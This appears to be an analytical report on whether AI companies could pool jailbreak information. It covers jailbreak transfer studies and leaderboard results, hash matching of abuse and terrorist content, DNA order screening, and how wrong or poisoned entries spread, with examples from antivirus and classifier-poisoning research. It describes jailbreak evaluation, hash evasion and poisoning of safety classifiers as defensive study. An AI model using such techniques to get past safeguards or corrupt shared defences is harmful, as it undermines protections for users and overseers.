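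In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They tested 33 jailbreak strategies, each with 313 harmful requests, on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and collected ten answers to every prompt. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). They defined the jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of the ten scores.

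They also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that the model represents most similarly. If G and G′ are the resulting sets of neighbouring pairs for two models, their similarity is

|G∩G′| / |G∪G′|

which is the Jaccard similarity again, this time applied to neighbours instead of word sequences. A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another better when the two models were more similar, and no highly similar pair had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer as well.

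A pool could use this to set priorities. A jailbreak that works ten times out of ten at company A deserves faster treatment at company B than one that worked once, especially if the companies' models are alike. But Angell and colleagues tested models without the classifiers and monitoring that companies put around commercial ones. They also found that training one model on another's harmless answers makes jailbreaks transfer better between them, so distillation could make shared weaknesses more common.

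The best recent evidence on commercial systems comes from *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's full report on its leaderboard (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). An experienced tester assembled 500 jailbreaks, which the team ran on four companies' flagship models in July. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

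| Model | Universal jailbreaks among the same 500 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |

The first two numbers add up to 616, which is 116 more than the number of jailbreaks, so at least 116 were universal on both Grok and Gemini. At least half of the jailbreaks that worked on Gemini therefore also worked on Grok, though not necessarily for the same subject. None of them worked reliably on Anthropic's or OpenAI's model. Jailbreaks evidently still transfer between companies in 2026, but whether they do depends heavily on the target company's defences.

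Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and forums. They rarely used a published prompt unchanged, because they expected developers to have blocked the widely circulated ones. In their view, the underlying mechanism still carries over. The components combine into more than 100 million attacks, far too many to list. But only 23 of the components are core strategies that carry the harmful request, and a classifier could plausibly learn from examples of each.

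### How robust current models are

A pool adds most where models are still weak against known attacks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, gives one measure of this weakness, the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second over 7 hours. The table lists these times with FAR.AI's costs and the latest results from Gray Swan.

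| Test | Weakest result | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: expert time to a universal jailbreak, two systems | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Timm and colleagues: average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, four models | $58 (Grok 4.5) | None found; estimated at over $14,000 if one exists |
| Gray Swan: success of a single attempt to get help with biological weapons, three models from November 2026 | 6.2% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 2.9% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

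In AISI's tests, the expert broke the first system with an attack that was already public. If the developer had blocked that attack and its close variants, the expert would have had to find another. On the second system, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took about forty times as long as breaking the first. AISI credits the improvement to several extra layers of defence, including finding and fixing universal jailbreaks quickly.

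AISI still jailbroke the second system, as it had every other system it had tested. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, adds in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders improved. Protection also varied widely by subject. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A pool limited to the most serious risks, like the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, would not help with those other requests.

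AISI took six hours to break GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it in a test that began at the end of June. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards in between, but the methods also differed. Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks and left out methods that adjust a prompt in response to the model's answers. A model can therefore resist known techniques well and still be vulnerable to an expert who has a few hours to experiment.

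The leaderboard also raises doubts about who would gain from a pool. Anthropic would probably learn little from a jailbreak discovered on Grok, since Anthropic's model already resisted all 385 that worked on Grok. The makers of the weaker models have more to learn, but much of the material was already public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the time needed to find the components of some working jailbreaks with a search engine at about fifteen minutes. These companies' main problem seems to be building defences that use the examples. The most valuable entries would be new jailbreaks of the most resistant models, because these are hard to find and may well work on all the other models.

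Gray Swan's results are closer to a test of reuse. The company gathers attacks in public competitions and tries its test prompts on each new model. It keeps the prompts private, so developers can't simply block them word for word. Between 1.4% and 6.2% of attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons still succeeded on the November models. Some attacks therefore still work on models released after the attacks were invented, and a shared entry could help in those cases.

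In Gray Swan's competition of 16–27 November, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Of 4,508 participants, 1,179 broke a model at least once. If misuse follows a similar pattern, most people who try to jailbreak a strong model will fail with their own ideas, and a good template from somebody else would help them considerably.

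### What pooling would add

A rough estimate of the benefit to company B needs three shares:

- s, the share of attacks on B that another member saw first
- t, the share of those that reach B after the entry is live
- m, the share of those that the entry catches (the match rate)

The share of attacks that the pool stops is s × t × m. Suppose s is 0.4, t is 0.5 and m is 0.6. Out of 1,000 attacks on company B, another member has already seen 400. Of these, 200 arrive after the entry is live, and the entry catches 120, so the pool stops 12% of all the attacks.

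The result depends on which attacks are counted. If the 1,000 are attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the pool prevents 120 successes. If they are all attempts, and B's own defences would have stopped 90% of the 120 anyway, the pool prevents only 12 successes. Counting only attacks that would otherwise have succeeded is more useful, because it measures what the pool adds to a company's existing defences.

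An average also hides large differences between attackers. All the values in this table are invented, but they show how far apart the results could be:

| Attack | s | t | m | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular template, copied almost word for word | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 68% |
| Mixture used above | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 12% |
| Expert's new jailbreak, used within days | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1% |

Researchers have measured only one of the three factors, the match rate, and only in experiments. Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier cut attack success on unseen variants by 93.6%, BinaryShield's fingerprints caught 95% of machine-written paraphrases, and about half the effect of OpenAI's 2023 safeguard survived rewording. An assumed match rate of 0.6 is within that range. But the attackers in the first two experiments weren't trying to evade the defence, and no study has measured the match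 rate on attacks that moved from one company to another.

For t there are only indirect clues. Suppose the delay between an attack's first appearance at one company and its arrival at another follows an exponential distribution with an average of L days. If an entry takes d days to go live, then

t = e^(−d/L)

The 23-day lag that Shen and colleagues found between platforms is a poor substitute for the lag between companies, but it is the only published figure for jailbreaks. With L = 23 days, t is 96% if the entry is live after one day, 74% after a week and 27% after a month. If an entry took 19 days, the time between Fable 5's withdrawal and its return with a new classifier, t would be 44%.

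Companies can probably act faster than that for simpler fixes. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test of biological safeguards change from day to day, and cites this as evidence that developers keep modifying deployed systems. But frequent changes don't show how long any one fix took. The Forum could publish how long fixes take for the jailbreaks its members exchange.

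Nobody has published a measurement of s, the share of attacks that another company saw first. The overlap between Grok and Gemini shows that many jailbreaks would work at both companies, but not that the same jailbreaks are used against both. The share of attacks that a database stops also cannot exceed s. In the illustration, where s is 0.4, raising both t and m to 0.95 would increase the share stopped from 12% to 36%, but no improvement in speed or matching could raise it above 40%. If s were 0.05, a perfect database would stop 5% of attacks.

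## Matching dangerous outputs

A pool can also store harmful content itself, so that developers can compare a model's outputs against it. Technology companies already share such lists for images and videos of child sexual abuse and terrorism, with millions of entries. The lists work because people upload the same files repeatedly. A language model rarely writes the same answer twice, so the method works poorly for chatbot answers, although it still suits a few kinds of output.

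### From a picture to 256 bits

Perceptual hashes are fuzzy hashes for images and video that change little when a file is resized or recompressed. Facebook, now Meta, released one called PDQ in 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains that the company hashes the terrorist propaganda it removes and shares the hashes with other companies so they can take down the same material.

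Suppose company A wants to recognise a photograph of a paper boat. PDQ works in three steps:

1. It converts the photograph to shades of grey, blurs it and shrinks it to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
2. It describes that grid as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes, and keeps the strengths of 256 of the broadest. Engineers call this a discrete cosine transform.
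3. It finds the median of the 256 strengths and writes a 1 for each pattern above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The result is a 256-bit hash that reflects the rough layout of light and dark. Saving the photograph at lower quality mostly affects fine detail, which PDQ has already thrown away, so the hash hardly changes. PDQ also gives each image a quality score, because a nearly uniform picture such as a blank wall has too few features for a useful hash.

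Like BinaryShield, the software compares two codes by counting the bits that differ, a number called the Hamming distance. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) gives 128 as the expected distance between two random PDQ codes. PDQ's designers treat a distance of 30 or less as a confident match. If every bit were an independent coin toss, two unrelated images would come that close with a probability of about 10⁻³⁸. Accidental matches are more likely than that because the bits in real images' codes are not independent.

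PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, is older and more widely used. Its code has 1,152 bits, and researchers usually treat it as a list of numbers and measure the straight-line distance between two lists:

L2(x, y) = √(Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's algorithm or threshold, and companies need a licence to use it, so outsiders have had to test it with leaked code.

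A video hash also has to account for time. Facebook's TMK+PDQF samples a video at 15 frames per second, computes a version of PDQ for each frame and combines the results into weighted averages. The full signature is 258 kilobytes, about 8,000 times the size of a PDQ code. To speed up matching, the software first compares a one-kilobyte summary and compares the rest only if the summaries are similar enough. A simpler method, vPDQ, hashes frames separately and, as Meta describes it, matches two videos by how many similar frames they share.

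### The databases

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that began in 2017 with four member companies, runs a shared database of hashes of terrorist content. When one member finds such content, it computes a hash, labels it and adds it to the database if the content meets GIFCT's inclusion rules. A second member hashes each new upload and checks for a match in the database. If an upload matches, that member can have a person review it and then acts under its own policies. Adding a hash never automatically removes anything from another member's platform.

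According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. These represented about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. GIFCT reported the same number of distinct items a year earlier, up 38,000 from 2023.

GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic as one of seven companies that joined GIFCT in 2025, but not among the 23 platforms and companies that use the database or are connecting to it. Those 23 are mainly services where users post their own content. Members also get research and alerts about attacks, so an AI company may have reasons to join even if it never checks a hash.

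The lists for child sexual abuse material are larger. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, had 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. It added 317,101 that year, and 54 member organisations subscribed to the list. People assess every image before its hash is added. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes these hashes as exact, so changing one pixel produces a new hash. Exact matching can't mistake one picture for another, but it misses a copy that somebody has only resaved.

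The Tech Coalition, an alliance of 60 companies working against child sexual abuse online, surveys its members about the tools they use. According to its *Annual transparency report 2025*, 37 of the 57 companies that responded used PhotoDNA and 13 used PDQ. Many also matched uploads against several outside lists, including the IWF's, which 22 used. Thirteen had no video hashing, down from 17 in 2024.

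Members that use different video hashes cannot use each other's entries, and companies with different embedding models have the same problem. The Coalition, Meta, Google and others dealt with this by hashing more than 784,000 known abuse videos held by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), so that companies using different formats could all match against its collection. A jailbreak pool that kept only fingerprints could not do this, because it would have no originals to fingerprint again.

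### Large lists, little evidence of effect

These figures show that companies can agree on common formats and maintain millions of entries for years, but they do not measure how much abuse the lists prevent. In its chapter on hash sharing, GIFCT counts hashes, items and labels but gives no number of uploads matched or removed. The IWF figures likewise cover entries and subscribers but not blocked uploads. The Tech Coalition acknowledges that the impact of preventing abuse is "inherently difficult to measure" and instead counts the safety measures its members adopt.

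The Coalition's best evidence comes from Lantern, a programme through which companies warn each other about suspicious accounts and activity. In 2025, 31 companies shared nearly a million signals, which contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. In one case, the payments company Block used signals from a Meta investigation to find 18 linked accounts. Law enforcement later confirmed that information from Meta had contributed to several arrests. But Lantern is closer to a warning service than a hash list, and the totals don't show how many of these accounts the companies would have found anyway.

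Removing material from the web is a separate problem, and removal is often slow even as hotlines exchange more reports. According to INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025*, the 57 hotlines in its network exchanged 4.78 million records of suspected abuse material in 2025, about four and a half times as many as in 2024. Only 10% of removals took place within a day, and 69% took more than a week. INHOPE cautions that the true times may be shorter because staff record them by hand. It links some of the delays to forums and uncooperative hosts, which better hashing would not fix.

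A company could measure the benefit of a shared list fairly easily by counting the matches that its own list or classifier would have missed.

### Why the same files come back

Even without that measurement, good evidence suggests that the same material keeps circulating. In March 2019, a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Dalins and colleagues cite the attack as an example of people making small changes to footage to avoid exact hash matches, then redistributing it on a large scale. By the end of 2025, GIFCT had 90,772 hashes with the Christchurch label and 119,764 for footage of a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, but only three for an attack in Louisville, Kentucky.

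A hash count overstates the number of different versions, because some companies hash the same file with several methods. Still, many of the hashes added in 2025 were probably further versions of known material. Members added about 123,500 hashes that year, while the number of distinct items stayed at about 408,000, although the removal of old entries could have offset the addition of some new items.

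People who share an abuse image or an attack video want others to see that particular picture or footage. They can recompress it or add a logo, but changing it too much would defeat their purpose, so most copies stay close to the original. Each new copy also does further harm to the people it shows, so blocking even the thousandth upload is worthwhile.

### Altered images and accidental matches

Dalins and colleagues at the Australian Federal Police and Monash University tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten investigations. When they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96% still matched at the threshold of 30, and about 95% kept the same code. When they covered part of each image with a large opaque logo, PDQ missed just over half of the images. On 3,366 videos, TMK+PDQF recognised every file after a change of format, resolution or compression, but it missed most of them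 after some visible edits.

McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, applied several edits to 250,000 ordinary photographs and measured how far each one moved the PDQ code. Their averages, converted here to bits, were:

| Compared with the original | Average distance (of 256 bits) |
|---|---|
| Saved at much lower quality | 2 |
| Enlarged by half | 6 |
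| Small watermark added | 26 |
| Three other simple edits | 83, 101 and 127 |
| Unrelated photograph | 128 |

PDQ did no better than chance on the last of the three edits, although a person would recognise the picture at once. Raising the threshold from 30 to 90 would catch many copies with the mildest edit but would also produce more accidental matches.

Claims about PhotoDNA's accuracy are harder to check. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024) found that it is robust to compression but less so to cropping. The paper also quotes NCMEC's claim that PhotoDNA produces under one false positive in a trillion and misses under 2% of copies, but urges caution because the claim lacks details. The European Commission has cited a false positive rate of at most one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced that figure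 to a 2019 report by Farid, which does not explain how he arrived at it.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel then ran PhotoDNA on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, of which at least 4,629 were near-duplicates that it should have matched. They used two thresholds from earlier research:

| L2 threshold | Near-duplicates missed | Pairs of different images matched |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.1% | 1 |
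| 175 | 17.8% | 32 |

There were no false matches in a collection of photographs without people. Faces probably cause more false matches because portraits have similar layouts, which makes many bits of the code predictable.

False matches are rare per comparison but more common per upload, because a platform compares each upload with a whole list. The face collection contains about 20.5 billion possible pairs, so a single false match is not far from one in 50 billion comparisons. If the same rates held for a list as long as the IWF's 3.2 million entries, about one harmless portrait in 6,400 would match something at the stricter threshold, and about one in 200 at the looser one. These figures are rough. The one-in-6,400 figure rests on a single false match, and real uploads are much more varied than a collection of celebrity portraits.

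The share of near-duplicates missed may overstate the problem too. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted some separate photographs of almost the same pose as near-duplicates, but a hash list mainly needs to catch copies of one file. They had no access to real abuse images and acknowledge that error rates on those may be lower. For evidence from actual use, they cite Meta's report that 0.12% of its matches in 2024 proved wrong after appeals. That rate is low but far above one in 50 billion, and it includes only the mistakes Meta found.

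*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) derives a mathematical description of PhotoDNA's algorithm and uses it to alter a picture almost invisibly so that it no longer matches, or to make a harmless picture match a listed one. Both attacks had success rates at or near 100%. Keeping the algorithm secret had therefore given PhotoDNA only limited protection. A list can still stop the many people who repost files unaltered, but a match alone is weak evidence that somebody shared illegal material. The stored entry can also be wrong, as when Meta mistakenly added a political cartoon to its bank.

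### Two answers to one question

Someone who wants to know how to fold a paper boat doesn't care how the instructions are worded. Two chatbot answers might read:

- "Fold the sheet in half, then fold both top corners down to the centre line. Turn up the strip along each bottom edge, open the hat and flatten it into a square."
- "Start by halving your paper. Bring the upper corners together so they meet in the middle, then lift the two lower flaps outward. Pull the shape open from below until it forms a diamond."

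Both answers describe the same folds. They share seven words, including "the", "in" and "a", but no three-word sequence, so their Jaccard similarity is zero. If company A stored an exact or fuzzy hash of the first answer, company B would not recognise the second.

The wording varies because a language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Once the software picks "Start" instead of "Fold", the probabilities for all later tokens change. If a second answer had a 90% chance of repeating the first one's token at each step, its chance of repeating all 200 tokens of a short answer would be 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion.

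A developer can make the software always choose the most probable token, so that the same prompt normally gets the same answer. But a user can still get different wording by changing the prompt slightly, or by asking for a different format, reading level or language. Some jailbreaks have the model write its answer in a cipher.

Image lists have this problem less, because an abuse image is harmful for what that particular picture shows. Dangerous instructions can be reworded and still give an attacker the same information, as long as a person can follow them.

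Embeddings would do better than hashes, since the two boat answers are about the same thing and would get similar lists of numbers. But a craft teacher's remarks on paper hats would get similar numbers too. With chemistry or computer security, the developer would need to distinguish working instructions from a textbook's general explanation of the same subject. The two may differ only in a few details, which a measure of overall similarity can easily miss. A safety classifier trained on both kinds of text should distinguish them better. Developers already run such classifiers on outputs, so a list of fingerprints from old answers would add little.

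### Outputs worth matching

Generated abuse images are better suited to hash matching. An image generator also starts from random numbers and produces a new picture each time, so nobody has a hash of it at first. But once someone shares the picture, it circulates like any other file. The Christian Institute's *AI-made child abuse videos see 260-fold increase* quotes IWF figures of 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. If an analyst confirms such a video and lists its hash, other platforms can block later copies without judging how it was made.

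The lists can help even before a model generates anything. The IWF warns that people often make this material from images of real victims. An AI company that lets users upload pictures could check each upload against the lists and refuse to process a match. Companies need classifiers for pictures and videos that no list contains. The number of Tech Coalition members using image classifiers rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025. A group of members including leading AI companies has written a common template for reporting generated abuse images to NCMEC, with fields for the prompt, the output and any platform where the image has spread.

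Matching also works for text that a model repeats word for word. Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and a user might get one to recite an attacker's manifesto or the source code of a known malicious program. Fuzzy hashing suits this case, but Jaccard similarity is the wrong measure when a long document contains only a short stretch of matching text. Let A be the set of three-word sequences in the answer and D the set in the stored document. A better measure is the share of the answer that comes from the document, known as containment:

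C(A, D) = |A∩D| / |A|

Suppose a 500-word answer includes 300 consecutive words from a 10,000-word manifesto. If no three-word sequence repeats within either text, the answer has 498 such sequences, the manifesto has 9,998 and they share 298. The Jaccard similarity is only 0.03, which suggests at most a weak match, but the containment, the share of the answer's sequences that also appear in the manifesto, is 0.60. Members could use this method to share hashed pieces of known documents, if they were willing to allow news reports and academic work that quote those documents.

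Only 200 of the 408,000 items in GIFCT's existing database, or about 0.05%, are texts. An AI company that connected to it would find it far more useful for checking uploaded pictures than for checking a chatbot's answers.

### Screening orders for DNA

Some dangerous outputs are useless until someone turns them into a physical object. A user who gets the genetic sequence for a toxin from an AI system still has to obtain the DNA, which laboratories commonly order from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with lists of hazardous sequences. When an order resembles an entry, staff can investigate the sequence and the customer before deciding whether to make the DNA.

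This screening looks for similarity because different sequences can do the same biological job. In a 2025 *Science* paper, Wittmann and colleagues tested four screening tools on variants of hazardous proteins that they had designed using AI. The tools were good at recognising the natural versions but unreliable on the redesigned ones. Before a software update, one tool missed more than three-quarters of the variants. The updated tools caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their harmful function.

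That leaves about 3% of the most worrying variants undetected. Wittmann and colleagues also relied on computer predictions of which proteins would still work and did not make them in a laboratory. Even so, the improvement is much larger than anyone could expect from a list of chatbot answers, because a redesigned protein must still fold into a working shape, which limits how far its sequence can change. The screening company also sees the order regardless of which AI model produced the sequence or whether the user needed a jailbreak to get it. However, an attacker can avoid the check by finding a supplier that doesn't screen.

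## How wrong entries spread

A shared database can lead developers to block more harmless prompts, because every member that trusts a wrong entry repeats the mistake. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, so a developer that blocks prompts automatically will block some harmless ones. Staff at a DNA company, by contrast, can investigate a suspicious order before refusing it.

### When attacks are rare

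Suppose company B receives 100 million prompts a day, of which 10,000 are jailbreaks. Its detector flags 99.7% of the jailbreaks and 0.1% of the harmless prompts, the rates Piet and colleagues reported for their retrained detector. It therefore flags 9,970 jailbreaks and 99,990 harmless prompts, so only about 9% of the prompts it flags are jailbreaks.

In general, let π be the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, R the share of jailbreaks the detector catches and F its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

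πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is 0.0001, so there are 9,999 harmless prompts for every jailbreak, and F matters far more than R. The table shows what happens if company B improves one or the other. The last row assumes that one attempt in five, an invented figure, is an exact copy of a stored jailbreak.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
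| Catches 99.7%, flags 0.1% of harmless prompts | 9,970 | 99,990 | 9% |
| Catches 100%, flags 0.1% | 10,000 | 99,990 | 9% |
| Catches 99.7%, flags 0.01% | 9,970 | 9,999 | 50% |
| Exact hashes | 2,000 | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

Whether 9% is tolerable depends on what company B does with an alarm. Blocking one harmless prompt in a thousand may be only a nuisance to most users. But if B closed an account after each alarm, and each alarm came from a different user, it would punish about ten innocent people for every guilty one.

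Security researchers have known for decades that when attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small computer network with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every trace could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be right. Axelsson also cited studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false.

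Laboratory tests can hide the problem because attacks are far more common in them than in real use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of such detectors, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. When 2% of sessions were assumed to contain an attack, one of the paper's own detectors raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only one session in a thousand contained an attack, the formula above implies that about 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

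Exact hashes avoid nearly all of these false alarms but miss every reworded jailbreak. Their accuracy depends almost entirely on whether each entry belongs in the pool. If somebody lists a harmless prompt by mistake, the hash will block it every time.

### One mistake at several companies

Suppose company A writes a rule that matches one harmless prompt in a million. At 100 million prompts a day, it wrongly blocks 100 of them. If five other companies of the same size adopt the rule, the total rises to 600 a day. When one chatbot wrongly refuses a request, the user can usually try another, but a shared entry may make every member's chatbot refuse it.

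Agreement between members can also look like confirmation when some of them have only copied another's decision. Suppose each company wrongly approves 5% of the harmless prompts that people submit as jailbreaks. If three companies review every submission and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly approve only 0.0125% of the harmless prompts (0.05³). If two of them accept the first company's decision without checking it, the error rate is still 5%, although the pool shows three companies in agreement.

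Match counts can mislead in a similar way. A pool might use them to decide which entries matter most, but an entry that matches thousands of prompts a day could describe either a popular jailbreak or a popular harmless phrase. Somebody has to read a sample of the matched prompts to find out which.

### How antivirus companies copied false alarms

Antivirus companies have spread wrong entries by copying each other's verdicts, which they could see on VirusTotal. Some had a commercial reason to do so. Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research site, explains that magazines often ranked products by running them on huge collections of files. The testers couldn't check every file, so they treated many as malicious simply because several scanners had flagged them. A product that correctly ignored a harmless file in the collection then looked worse than one that had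 copied the error.

A German computer magazine demonstrated that antivirus scanners copy false detections from one another. It created a harmless program, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the program to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

Kaspersky repeated the experiment in 2010 with 20 harmless files. It added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over the next few days. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten, with up to 14 companies flagging the same file. Kaspersky acknowledged that some of these alarms probably came from the other products' aggressive rules. It gave no figure for the ten files it had not flagged, which would have helped to separate those alarms from copied ones.

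ESET, a rival whose product had not flagged the files, pointed out on its blog WeLiveSecurity that several companies had flagged only one or two of them. At least one had labelled the files "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner. The number 14 therefore overstates how widespread the copying was. ESET also mentioned that at least two products had reportedly gone on to flag a trivial program built with the same software tools as Kaspersky's files. It wondered whether a company had turned the false entries into a broader rule, which would have spread the mistake to programs that nobody had listed.

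The two companies later published a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, which noted that VirusTotal's operator had never endorsed using the service to validate samples. The scanners' verdicts were a useful starting point for analysis, but some companies had relied on them instead of analyzing the samples.

Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, got a similar result without flagging anything itself. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at first, and a week later about half of all the products did. This is weaker evidence than Kaspersky's experiment, because Sharov was recalling a test from more than three years earlier and named none of the products. But it suggests that a false alarm can start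 as an honest error and then spread.

### Alleged sabotage

In August 2015, Reuters reported a much more serious allegation. Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees said the company had tricked rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files, partly to punish companies it believed were copying its work. They said staff had inserted malicious code into copies of common files and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that rivals' products would flag the originals too.

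Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said that its only experiment was the public one in 2010 and that it had itself been a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. According to Reuters, that incident led Kaspersky to flag files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform. Sharov also doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked its rivals.

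Such attacks did happen. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program began quarantining legitimate printer software, and its research director, Dennis Batchelder, needed about six hours to work out why. Someone had added malicious code to a copy of the printer file, and the legitimate file looked so similar that the program blocked it too. Batchelder's team later found thousands of other altered files. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer file, and the affected companies never identified the culprits.

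Microsoft was right to flag the altered file, because it contained malicious code. The harm came from matching similar files, which is also how a fuzzy hash or embedding search catches reworded jailbreaks. An exact hash of the altered file would not have matched the printer software.

Leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks. Security executives told Reuters that by 2015 such false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because companies were less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and spent more on checking. Members of a jailbreak pool would also be direct competitors, and each could gain if a rival's chatbot started refusing harmless requests.

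### A cartoon in Meta's matching bank

A wrong entry can also stay in a database after many people have shown it is wrong. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that criticised police violence. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an entry in one of the company's matching banks, which are lists of hashes of prohibited content. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations.

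The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports that Meta also removed other copies of the cartoon and that 215 users appealed. Reviewers agreed with 210 of them, or 98%. But a successful appeal restored only that user's post, while the entry stayed in the bank and could keep triggering removals.

Meta already had two safeguards that should have helped. Two reviewers had to agree before an image was added to this type of bank, and an automatic system detected the unusual number of successful appeals and alerted engineers. The entry was still active a month later, when the Board contacted Meta about the case. It is unclear whether the engineers ever told the people who could have removed it.

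The digital rights group CDT (2022) thought the bank was probably Meta's own list rather than the GIFCT database, so this mistake probably stayed within one company. It would have been harder to notice in a shared pool. If the 215 appeals had been spread evenly over six companies, each would have received about 36, and perhaps none would have noticed a pattern.

### Poisoning

An attacker can also poison a database by adding false entries so that members block harmless items. In the 2000s, researchers built systems that automatically wrote signatures for new worms (programs that copy themselves across networks). *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an attacker could trick such a system into writing signatures for normal traffic. The system would then cut off its own users, much as an allergic person's immune system reacts to something harmless.

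An obvious defence is to test each new signature on a collection of normal traffic and reject any that match. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argued that common characteristics of real traffic prevent this from fully solving the problem, and they devised two attacks that get past such a test.

Poisoning can also make a signature too narrow. Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* that an attacker can mislead a signature generator even if every sample it learns from is a real attack. The attacker includes irrelevant features in the early samples, the generator makes them part of the signature, and later attacks leave them out. In one of their scenarios, the generator would otherwise have stopped a worm after it infected 0.5% of vulnerable computers, but this technique let the worm reach 33%. Similarly, if every early copy of the harbour story mentioned a lighthouse, an automatic rule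 might require the word "lighthouse" and miss the next version. Confirming that each submission is a working jailbreak would not prevent this.

Classifiers that learn from shared examples have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues tampered with some of the jailbreaks submitted to a rapid-response system. The system retrained its classifier on imitations of these jailbreaks, so the tampering corrupted its training data. Altering 18 submissions poisoned 1% of the 6,000 training examples, and the retrained classifier flagged 98% of harmless questions about professional law. Across five such attacks, each on a different subject, it flagged an average of only 4.7% of questions on other subjects, so a developer that tested it on a general sample might not notice the problem. In other tests, it flagged more than 90% of harmless questions that mentioned a particular company's chatbot, and Huang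 and colleagues also made it miss real jailbreaks.

Screening submissions with another language model caught most of the altered ones but missed 10.3%, and it rejected 3.8% of the good ones. At that rate, an attacker who needed 18 altered submissions to get through would have to send about 175, and a pool that tracked its contributors could notice so many rejections from one source. Writing the imitations with a model trained to resist this kind of tampering reduced false positives on the law questions from 98% to zero, but Huang and colleagues expect stronger attacks to get past this defence.

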